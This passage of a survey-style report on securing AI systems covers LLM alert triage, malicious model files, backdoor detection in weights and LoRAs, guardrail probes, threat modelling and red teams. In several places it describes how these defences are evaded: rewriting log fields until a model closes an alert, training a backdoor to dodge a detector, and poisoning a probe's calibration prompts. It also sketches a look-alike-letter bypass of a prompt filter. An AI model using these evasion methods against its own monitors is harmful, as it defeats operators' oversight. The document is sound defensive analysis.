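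Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found the same weakness using recorded attacks. They replayed four days of logs from a staged attack and gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model had to search the logs itself before it closed an alert or sent it to an analyst. They tried five common ways of organising this work, such as taking a majority vote or asking the model to review its own answer. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

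The transcripts suggest that empty searches were part of the problem. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned at least one record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One self-checking design corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

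Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which uses three copies of the model. One investigates and proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109. In a smaller test, removing the deciding copy clearly worsened the results, while removing the challenger made no statistically clear difference and cut the amount of text used by more than half. A company on a budget could probably do without the challenger.

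AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. If the same rates held for the 10,010 daily alerts in the example above, it would escalate about 117 false alarms and 9.6 real alerts, so about one in 13 escalated alerts would be real. It would cost about $1,090 a day. Processing each day's alerts would take 35 hours, so at least two copies would have to run at the same time.

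Those rates may not hold in other settings. Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test came from noisy scanning of a website, and AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an attempt to gain higher privileges. In a second scenario, where about 6% of 337 alerts belonged to attacks, it caught 95% of the attack alerts. The attacks were recorded in advance, so the attackers could not adapt.

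Smaller tests have produced higher scores but weaker evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of 100 alerts, half of them real. On a second set of 35 alerts, it caught four of the five attacks. It made no mistakes on the 80 false alarms in the two sets, but a system that wrongly escalated 3% of false alarms would still have about a 9% chance of the same result. At 10,000 false alarms a day, that error rate would produce 300 wrong escalations.

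Human analysts also make mistakes. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts recognise about 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. With 10,000 false alarms a day, they would fail to reject 2,000 to 3,000, assuming they had time to review them all.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model may decide. A fixed policy sends every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst, and the model may close other alerts only when it reports high confidence. Over three simulated periods, the system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. Most of the attacks it detected reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Only 25 depended on the model, which missed none of them but missed four in three later periods. The policy did not fix the weakness against new attack types, of which the whole system found 17%.

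Canale also let an attacker rewrite text in the logged fields until the model closed the alert. Within eight tries, this worked on 56% of the cases that the smaller Gemini model had kept open with the original text. It hid none of the seven attacks tried against the complete system, because each attack also triggered alerts that the attacker could not influence.

Letting software act on the model's output saves time but causes mistakes. In the simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and 6 human reviews a day. Two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. Having a person review every alert stopped 32 attacks, but the median delay rose to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews to 76 a day. For the example company, it seems sensible to let software revoke a single training job's credential but to ask a person before it shuts down the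 assistant for all staff.

### Malicious model files

A company can also run a downloaded model in isolation and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which loads a model, gives it an artificial input and records the requests it makes to the operating system. Loading a model normally causes thousands of these requests, most of them from the surrounding software. To separate the model's own behaviour from the rest, ModelShield marks the moment when a loading or answering function starts and carries the mark into any processes that function launches. It then compares the model's behaviour with 195 attack patterns.

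ModelShield raised no false alarms on an independent dataset. It also caught all 29 published tricks for hiding malicious code from scanners that read files without running them. Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models from three public platforms and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the machine and had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times before they found it. Half the scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

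Four existing scanners found between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield caught. The comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any models that ModelShield missed, and nobody knows how many there were. ModelShield does not detect malicious code that stays inactive during the scan. The techniques used to hide the code were aimed at other scanners, so the test does not cover attackers who adapted to ModelShield.

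Malicious models are rare enough for the base rate to matter here too. Ali and Case found 41, or about one in 3,500. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless models would have raised about 145 false alarms to find those 41. A test with no false alarms is encouraging, but a platform needs to know the false alarm rate to a small fraction of a percent.

### Poisoned updates

Watching a model load does not reveal a backdoor in its weights, because a backdoored model makes the same operating system requests as a clean one. Several methods instead examine what changed between versions. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) proposes comparing each update with the last clean version and flagging changes that are unusually large compared with earlier clean updates. The company's locked copies can also supply the clean version this method needs.

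Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, studied adapters, small files of changes added to a larger model. They summarised each adapter's weights in 20 numbers and trained a classifier on clean and poisoned examples. It correctly classified every unseen test adapter for three models of 2 to 3 billion weights. The classifier needs many labelled examples, and detection may be harder for larger models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a study in which this kind of detection was perfect for a model of 1.5 billion weights but little better than guessing at 7 billion.

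Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tune strengthens some of the same tokens, so Khilar compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes and looks for a token that stands out only in the suspect model. The top candidate was part of the real trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a rescaled version of the test flagged none of six clean models.

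These models were small, and the largest had well under a billion weights. An attacker who knew the method could train the model to keep Khilar's measure low, which reduced recovery to zero while the backdoor still worked every time. Detectors generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

The example company has both the base model and the fine-tuned one, so it could use such a comparison to look for poison in its own records. But the subtraction removes everything the two models share, including any backdoor that came with the original download.

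Testing only the model's behaviour finds less. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers ran six backdoored models up to 200 times, either repeating the same prompt or feeding each answer back in as the next input. The trigger appeared in 0% to 7% of the attempts, and one model never produced it. Hughes and colleagues noticed that some poisoned models also scored very differently from clean ones on tests of truthfulness. A team could track such scores from release to release with little effort, though a normal score would not prove that a model is clean.

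### Hostile inputs

If a backdoor gets past these checks, the company can still try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) also compares the fine-tuned model with its original, but uses the result to monitor the model while it runs. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then measures how strongly each input activates them. An input whose activation falls outside the range seen so far raises an alert.

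Across nine set-ups with known types of backdoor, the method flagged 93% to 100% of inputs containing a trigger and fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. Khilar gives 56% to 100% for the same work. The backdoors came from earlier research and were not designed to avoid this detector.

If staff ask the assistant 10,000 questions a day, "fewer than 1%" could still mean nearly 100 alerts. The detector also widens its normal range after each alert, so it may miss later uses of the same trigger. The operator therefore has to investigate the first alert, or stop the range from widening until someone has done so.

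A more common kind of detector looks for harmful requests in general. A small classifier, called a probe, scores each prompt based on the model's internal activity, and the operator sets a threshold so that the probe flags, say, 1% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when the operator updates the model but leaves the probe and threshold unchanged.

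In ten of 18 cases, measured across 16 updates to public models, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled. In one case it fell to half or less, so the probe had become more permissive. The largest change was from 1.01% to 15.12%. For an assistant that receives 10,000 harmless questions a day, false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 1,500.

The usual quality check did not reveal the problem because it measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and this hardly changed. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same while many harmless prompts move above the threshold. In the first nine cases, Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. The example company should do this as part of approving each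 new version.

### Sensitive logs and attacks on the monitor

Monitoring creates a second store of confidential data. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging system records the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend measuring how many sensitive fields the system masks before storage and recording who reads the logs. But their checks for hostile prompts need the raw text because these checks search for hidden characters and suspicious phrases.

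The company could run those checks as each prompt arrives and then store only the result and a masked copy. But it could not then run a better detector over the old raw prompts after discovering an attack, which matters if attackers go undetected for a long time. Encrypting the raw prompts and keeping them for a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise.

An outside service that sorts alerts has access to their contents. The company can avoid this by running an open model itself. On 300 alerts, AIDA worked as well with Qwen3.5, an open model with 9 billion weights, as with GPT-4.1, though four other open models did worse. Running a model locally can cost more. Canale estimated that two simulated days of calls to Gemini 4 would cost about $2, while reserving a graphics processor for the same time would cost about $190.

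Recording less also saves money, but the effect on detection depends on which data the company drops. In Canale's simulation, removing the performance-monitoring data, 14% of all events, made no measurable difference to detection. Removing the records of running programs cut the share of attacks found from 72% to 28%.

An intruder can attack the monitor itself, for example by blocking or falsifying records before they reach the tamper-evident log. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events that each machine sent with those that arrived. This detects events lost in transit, but not events that a compromised machine never sends. The tables that link people to devices are another weak point. When Canale removed the list of devices, false alarms from the joined method rose by 64%.

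An attacker can also tamper with the stored prompts used to reset a probe's threshold. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 harmless prompts with harmful ones that scored especially high. This raised the new threshold so much that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. In some runs, an attacker who controlled the model update could also hide one category of harmful request from the probe without triggering either of the checks that needed no new labels. A later test with labelled harmful prompts did detect this attack.

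The company could keep its reference prompts in locked storage so an intruder could not swap any of them later. Someone would still have to read all 1,000 before locking them, because ten bad prompts are enough to disable the probe.

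## Assessments of whole architectures

The tests described so far each examined one defence, such as a signature check or a probe. An intruder will take the easiest way past the company's defences, so assessors also have to judge the design as a whole. They can check it against a catalogue of known attacks, estimate which class of attacker it would stop, attack the running system, or rehearse a recovery.

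### Threat modelling

To write a threat model, assessors usually draw the system's parts and mark each point where data passes between parts with different owners or permissions. In the example company, customer emails cross such a point when they enter the training set, and a model crosses one when the serving machine fetches it. For each point, the assessors list the possible attacks and the controls against them.

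Assessors can use two MITRE catalogues of attacks instead of relying on memory. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Both sort attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0020 for poisoning training data, so assessors can be sure they mean the same attack.

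MITRE's ATLAS catalogue grows fast enough to make a completed threat model outdated within months. In autumn 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A later count by EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. If so, any assessment finished in autumn 2025 is missing about a third of the entries. Much of the growth came from a project with 16 companies, largely about language models and AI agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

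Cunningham and Dotter also describe a new filter that sorts attack techniques by maturity, meaning the amount of evidence that they work. The lowest grade, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked only in research. The example company could use the filter to deal first with attacks that criminals already carry out.

Assessments of whole architectures usually produce a matrix of attacks and the controls against each. The matrix shows which attacks have a control, but not how well the control works. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a reference architecture discussed below, includes such a matrix. Its controls against data poisoning are lineage records, source checks, and integrity hashes, all applied where data enters. A hostile email from a real customer would pass them all, because none examines what the email contains.

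### Security levels

Security levels grade a design by the attackers it could keep out. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels for protecting model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 distinct methods of attack, estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker, and recommended a preliminary benchmark system for each level.

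| Level | Attackers that the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable cyber institutions, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same institutions, in their top-priority operations |

Level 3 seems a sensible target for the example company, which has to worry about ransomware gangs and dishonest staff. A government would gain little from stealing the company's fine-tuned copy of a public model. Attackers can choose their route, so the least protected route determines the company's level. Even with excellent encryption, the company will not reach level 3 if one bribed engineer can copy the weights.

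These levels concern theft, so a company could reach level 3 without any backups. They also rest on expert estimates of what attackers can do, and nobody has tested the 38 kinds of attack on finished systems at each of the five levels.

RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the same approach to research secrets, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It sets out 44 ways to attack these secrets and five levels of protection. The secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can give some of them away. The report describes what each level would probably require but does not recommend one.

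Another group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to make level 5 practical. When Thiergart (2025) described it in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, it had about 40 members and wanted US AI labs to have the option of level 5 within three years. By March 2026 it had 100 people in its technical track and had published a first draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They want labs to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings and chips because these take years to plan.

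Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in enclaves, isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails. The limit protects small models less. At one megabit per second, one terabyte of weights would take 93 days to leave, but 40 gigabytes, a plausible size for the example company's model, would take less than four days. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the limit may also make training across several sites infeasible, since large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

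The draft covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, so it is closer to a complete architecture than the 2024 levels were. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips do not meet their requirements and that the suppliers' own threat models leave out physical attacks. They require labs to screen outside data for poisoning but call reliable detection an open research problem. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is now prototyping mock level 5 data centres with leading labs. These prototypes could eventually provide the test results that the levels lack.

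### Red teams

A red team attacks a running system with its owner's permission. The two sides agree beforehand on a goal, such as making the assistant run an unapproved model, and on what is off limits, such as real customer records. Many exercises start with the team already holding an ordinary employee's login, because trying to trick someone into revealing a password would take days. The team records the time of each step. Afterwards, the company compares this record with its monitoring logs to see which steps raised an alert and how long staff took to respond, neither of which a matrix can show.

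A successful attack proves that a design has a hole, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it has none. Suppose a design has five holes and a red team has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. The team has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one, but on average it finds 1.5 and misses 3.5. If the design has only one hole, the team will miss it 70% of the time. With a second team of equal skill, the chance that both miss it is 49%, or higher if they try the same things.

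Results also go out of date, because a new model version or system prompt can introduce a vulnerability that was absent during the exercise. Cunningham and Dotter describe one remedy, scripted attacks that a company can replay. The first scenarios attack a company chatbot with prompt injection, text that the model mistakenly follows as instructions. Users can swap in a different model. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers. The example company could run such scripts before each release, and OpenAI plans to make automated red teaming continuous. Scripts only repeat attacks that somebody has already thought of, so they complement skilled human attackers rather than replace them.

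### Recovery drills

A recovery drill measures how much recent work the company loses (the recovery point) and how long restoration takes (the recovery time). If the company copies its records every night at 02:00 and an intruder wipes them at 16:00, it loses 14 hours of work. Recovery time is harder to predict without a drill.

Suppose the staff pretend that someone has replaced the assistant's weights, and they restore the last good version from locked storage with a stopwatch running:

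| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Decide which locked version is the last clean one | 2 hours |
| Issue new credentials for the registry and serving machines | 1 hour |
| Copy 40 gigabytes of weights at one gigabit per second | 5 minutes |
| Check the hashes, signature and approval | 5 minutes |
| Run the release tests | 3 hours |
| Restart the assistant | 20 minutes |

These invented figures add up to six and a half hours, of which copying takes five minutes. Faster storage would hardly help, but a written rule for choosing the clean version might save an hour or more. Copying speed would matter more for a large store of records, since 10 terabytes would take 22 hours over the same line.

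Drills also reveal dependencies that are missing from diagrams. Staff may discover that the key to the encrypted backups was on the server they are treating as lost, or that only one person knows how to run the release tests.

Drills cover only the failures that someone has imagined. For example, the drill above relies on an older version being clean, so it does not prepare a team for a backdoor that was in the original download.

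### An assessment of the example company

The company's assessors might start with four threats and write down what the first design does to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from each. In this design, one administrator account manages the storage, the registry and the alerts, and the retention locks are in governance mode, so a privileged user can override them.

| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Withstand | Recover |
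|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on the company's disks | Narrow write permissions | Alert when many files change at once | Assistant keeps running with the model already in memory | Locked copies of records and models |
| Different model placed in the registry | Signature and approval checks at loading | Alert when someone moves a label | Serving machine keeps the current version | Locked copy of the approved version |
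| Poisoned customer emails | Filters and human review | Comparison of new weights with a clean version | Few permissions for the assistant | Retraining on an older locked dataset |
| Stolen administrator account | Password and one-time code | Alerts, which the account can switch off | Nothing, as the account can approve models | Locked copies, which the account can unlock |

The last row shows that someone with the administrator's password can defeat or weaken all twelve controls. A matrix of the usual kind would still rate the design as covered, because every cell in the first three rows contains a control. The intruder can widen the write permissions, silence both alerts, stop the assistant, give it new permissions and delete the locked copies, including the clean version needed for comparing weights. They can also add hostile records to the training set after the reviewers have finished.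 The signature check would still keep out weights that the company never signed, but the intruder can approve one of the company's own signed experiments instead.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) explains that the April version split the old tactic of evading defences into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Part of this attack now fits ATT&CK better, and an assessor can ask separately who can switch the defences off.

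The company can fix most of the problem by dividing the account's powers. It could keep the locked copies in a separate cloud account in compliance mode, which prevents anyone from ending a lock early, require a second person for each approval, and send logs and alerts to a system that the administrator cannot change. A thief with the account could still wipe the live disks and stop the assistant, but the alert would go off and the copies would survive. The loss would be roughly what the company's drill measured, perhaps a day's work and some hours of downtime.

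The assessors should also check who can reset passwords. If one help desk worker can reset both the administrator's password and the second approver's, that worker becomes the single point of failure.

### Published architectures

Until recently, designers had few examples to follow. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) examined 42 documents from 20 organisations that practitioners consult, including MITRE and NIST, and found no guidance on the architecture of AI systems. They narrowed 1,161 academic articles to three, all reviews of other work, and drew 16 guidelines from them. Only one guideline appeared in more than one review. Several fuller designs have appeared since, but the ones below are still mostly descriptions.

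Schwarz's Countermind (2025), which has an immutable audit log, is the most detailed of these architectures. It sits between users and the model, where it checks the form of each request, limits which internal concepts the model may use in answering, and examines images and recordings separately. If the log for these files fails, the system blocks the request. This protects the record, but an attacker who can break the log can also stop part of the service.

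Schwarz expects direct prompt injection to succeed 95% of the time against an unprotected model, 40% against ordinary filters and less than 1% against Countermind. He has planned an evaluation to test these figures but has not carried it out. He mentions a policy file from a prototype, but leaves a proof of concept to future work. Readers who skip the text around his tables could easily mistake these predictions for measurements.

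One of the expected results also seems doubtful. Schwarz expects the first gate, which accepts only a small set of plain characters, to reject messages that disguise forbidden words with look-alike letters from other alphabets. But the user's software first encodes the whole message in the permitted characters, so that people can write in any language. The look-alike letters pass the gate in encoded form and reappear when the system decodes the message. The cryptographic code on the message doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that approved software sent the message, and a hostile user can type into approved software. A red team would probably find this weakness quickly.

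The zero trust reference architecture divides an AI system into four layers: data, the model supply chain, the development pipeline and question answering. At each boundary, a checkpoint allows or refuses a request and records evidence for auditors, such as a signature or a log entry. The design combines governance and monitoring with tamper protection for the logs. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* also proposes two scores. The Dataset Authenticity Index is the share of a dataset's segments whose hashes match their signed values. The Model Integrity Score is the product of three checks, on the weights, the architecture settings and the list of cryptographic components. Each check gives 1 or 0, so a single mismatch makes the score 0.

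Any dataset score below 1.0 deserves a full investigation, rather than the proposed one "proportional to the deviation". If an intruder changes one segment in 10,000, the score is 0.9999 and the proportional investigation would be small, but a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

Nobody has tested this architecture as a whole. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* describes an invented defence-network scenario with expected outcomes, and rates the architecture's feasibility as high in a self-assessment. The delays it gives for each check are planning assumptions. It leaves pilots and red-team exercises to future work, and acknowledges that a compromise of the hardware holding the keys remains a risk. It also notes that many organisations don't know which AI systems they run, so they can't place checkpoints around them.

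The governance control stack by Morgan (2026) focuses on records. Each release bundles the model version, dataset identifiers, settings and policies under one version number. Auditors mark each control as supported, partially supported or unsupported, based on the evidence for it. Logs store an explanation of each decision, recorded when the system made it, and monitoring tools check for gradual changes in behaviour. When a measure passes a threshold, a person investigates or rolls the system back.

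The bundle would help the example company, because restoring last month's weights while keeping this month's system prompt would create an untested combination. The stored explanations are less certain to help, since a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. Morgan developed the stack from existing literature and calls it conceptual. It has yet to be tested in real companies.

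In *Blockchain-Enabled Artificial Intelligence and AI Agents for Secure Data Sharing*, Verma (2026) proposes recording the provenance of data on a blockchain, a log that many computers hold jointly and extend only by agreement. Software would detect anomalies and agents would repair faults, under rules that the blockchain enforces. Verma builds on four of his own earlier studies, one of which tested anomaly detection on more than 500,000 records, separately from the other components. He lists scale, the conflict between privacy and transparency, and the control of autonomous agents as problems to solve before anyone relies on the combined system.

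A blockchain is useful when several organisations share data and none of them trusts the others to keep the log. The example company has a single log and can get the same tamper evidence by sending the log's latest fingerprint to an outside auditor.

In *Engineering Risk-Aware, Security-by-Design Frameworks for Assurance of Large-Scale Autonomous AI Models*, Tallam (2025) suggests registering a hash of every data batch and checkpoint in a Merkle tree. Tallam promises "provable guarantees of model behavior" in the abstract, but a Merkle tree can prove only that files have not changed. The figures in the national security case study come from other organisations' programmes, not from trials of the framework. Tallam also misidentifies the 2023 US executive order on AI, so the paper's details are worth checking before use.

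### Limits on disruption in finance

Financial regulators judge resilience by how disruption affects customers. British rules require firms to identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each (the most disruption they could accept), and show that they can stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that these rules already cover AI, but that many firms probably assess their models only for fairness and accuracy and never consider how a service would continue without them.

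In a five-step framework published in July 2026, Shelby proposes extending impact tolerances to wrong answers. Firms usually express a tolerance as a length of time, such as four hours without payments. An AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, for instance because a lender starts serving a new kind of customer, and this does not breach a time-based tolerance. Shelby wants firms to define in advance how bad the answers must be for the firm to treat the service as failed and switch to a fallback.

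For the example company, this could mean asking the assistant a fresh sample of 200 test questions every hour and switching it off if it gets five or more wrong. As with an alert threshold, setting this limit too low causes false alarms. If the assistant normally gets 1% of answers wrong, chance alone will produce five or more errors in about 5% of tests, or roughly once a day. Requiring two failed tests in a row reduces this to about once every two weeks, but lets a real fault produce bad answers for another hour.

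Shelby's framework centres on a matrix that sorts each AI component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. A customer assistant backed by a staffed call centre is in the second tier, because people can take over. A model that monitors payments is in the first and most dangerous tier if the firm has scrapped the old rule-based software. Shelby calls planning for fallbacks the most consequential step, and writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If the firm cuts its call centre staff because the assistant works well, the assistant moves towards the first tier even though the software has not changed. Firms can detect this shift only by switching the assistant off and seeing whether the remaining staff can cope.

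The examples are stylised, and no firm has tried the method. Shelby accepts that the tiers rest on qualitative judgement and need a proper measure. Checking for wrong answers is also much harder when the model belongs to an outside supplier, who may change it without notice. The example company runs its own copy, so it can at least be sure that the weights stay the same between tests.

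## Surveys and field measurements

Red teams and drills examine one company at a time, so researchers who want to know how common the controls are can survey many organisations or scan systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Surveys are the only practical way to learn about private matters such as backups, but the answers depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. Scans don't rely on respondents, but they cover only publicly reachable systems.

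### Ransomware victims and their backups

For Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries between January and March 2026. All worked for organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Sophos, which paid for the survey, sells firewalls and monitoring services.

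The criminals succeeded in encrypting data in 56% of the attacks. Sophos asked these 1,214 victims how their organizations got the data back, and 66% had used backups while 48% had paid the ransom. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and only 2% recovered nothing, so at least 16% must have done both. Sophos does not report why. Their backups may have been incomplete or slow to restore, or some may have paid to keep stolen data private, since the attackers had also stolen data in more than a quarter of the attacks that encrypted it.

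The share using backups rose from 54% in 2025, and Sophos attributes the rise to renewed investment. But the share was between 68% and 73% in the three surveys before 2025, and the number and mix of victims change every year.

Sophos recommends keeping backups offline or in immutable form, but gives no figures on how many victims did so, how often attackers reached the backups, or whether victims with intact backups recovered faster or at lower cost. Across all victims, the median recovery cost was $375,000 and the mean $1.7 million, excluding ransoms. Sixteen per cent recovered fully in less than a day, 55% within a week and 83% within a month. The example company's invented drill took six and a half hours, which would put the company in the fastest group, but the drill restored one model, not a whole network.

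A company can also have a security control without using it everywhere it is needed. Among 503 victims whose attackers got in with compromised credentials, 97% had multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code) "in some capacity", but Sophos suggests that many had not extended it to every system. Companies that say they have backups may likewise not have backed up every system.

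Sophos also asked what role the firewall played in identifying the attack. Criminals encrypted data at 50% of the organisations whose firewall identified the attack before the ransomware ran, and at 71% of those whose firewall never identified it. Early detection probably helps, but respondents were reconstructing events afterwards, clumsy attacks are easier both to detect and to stop, and Sophos, the survey's sponsor, sells firewalls.

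Differences between organisations can produce a gap like this even if a control has no effect. Suppose 80 of 100 large companies and 20 of 100 small ones have locked backups, and 70% of large companies and 40% of small ones recover within a week, with or without the locks. Then 64% of the companies with locked backups would recover within a week, compared with 46% of the others, and the whole difference would come from size. Size matters in the Sophos data, where 46% of the largest organisations but only 34% of the smallest stopped the attack before encryption. Budgets, staff and management probably matter too, and a survey would have to measure all of them to isolate the effect of the backups.

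### Access to AI systems and the cost of breaches

The best-known figures on access controls for AI come from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute for IBM, which sells security products. The 2026 edition covers 602 data breaches in 17 industries between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, and that only 40% of organisations used any access controls on AI models.

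Taken at face value, these two numbers imply that organisations without controls were nearly eight times as likely as the others to have an AI-related breach. But the 92% refers to "proper" controls and the 40% to any controls, so a company with weak controls could count towards both. Respondents may also be more likely to call their controls improper after a breach. And because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind, the study cannot show how often companies with good controls avoid breaches.

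The 92% may also rest on few companies. According to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*, only 13% of the 600 organisations in the previous edition had an AI-related breach. That is about 78 organisations, of which 97% lacked proper controls. If the 2026 group was about as large, the fall from 97% to 92% is a difference of about four companies, which is too few to show an improvement.

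IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 63% of the organisations it studied had no AI governance policies. This measures only whether a company has written rules, and a company with a policy may still load unsigned models on its serving machines.

Attackers got into about one in five of the companies affected in 2026 through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Joos (2026) also reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that running an open or a proprietary model made almost no difference. The example company's choice of an open model may therefore matter less than how it connects the assistant to its other systems.

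IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million and reports "cost savings" of $1.93 million from extensive use of AI and automation. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that breaches at organisations using these tools for security were 65 days shorter. Organisations that can afford to automate their security probably also have more analysts and better records, so "savings" may overstate the effect of the tools, which IBM sells.

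The study is widely covered in the press, but the articles all use the same data and so do not confirm one another. Sophos and IBM both report that weak access control is common among victims, which gives that finding some independent support, although both companies sell remedies for the problem. The figures specific to AI come only from IBM's study.

### Models in unsafe file formats

Researchers can count files in unsafe formats directly because model platforms are public. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) examined all 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found that 44.9% contained a file in the unsafe pickle format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) applied a similar download threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%).

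The apparent fall from 45% to 9% in a year may be partly due to differences between the two studies. Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories, while Kellas and colleagues included old ones, whose owners often keep the pickle file after adding a safer version. Kellas and colleagues also went by file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked the files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and excluded 580 that did not need pickle. Still, the gap is so wide that recent publishers have probably moved towards safer formats.

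Model files in older formats are being replaced slowly. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a model to Safetensors, its safe format, and proposes the change to the model's owner. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), owners had not merged 83.5% of these proposals.

A company can also load pickle files with a restricted loader, which permits only a short list of operations. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. A company that enforces the restriction or bans pickle will therefore lose some useful models.

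Few of these files are malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a tool that loaded 77,974 Hugging Face models, monitored their behavior, and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about one in 3,400. Ali and Case's scan, described earlier, found about one in 3,500. The similar rates from the two tools are encouraging, but both tools may miss the same kinds of attack, and a suspicious file is not always malicious.

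Hugging Face's scanner flags files much more readily. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result in Qin and colleagues' sample, it labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A company that investigated every warning would have to review about a third of the files.

Whatever their file format, some models have unusual designs that require their own Python code, which runs on the user's machine if the user allows it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. They are a small share of the total, since Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models, but they include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1.

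### Signatures and records of origin

In the most direct comparison of signing rates, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, checked what people published in 2023 on four platforms:

| Platform | Contents | Policy on signing | Signed | Valid signatures among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
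| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
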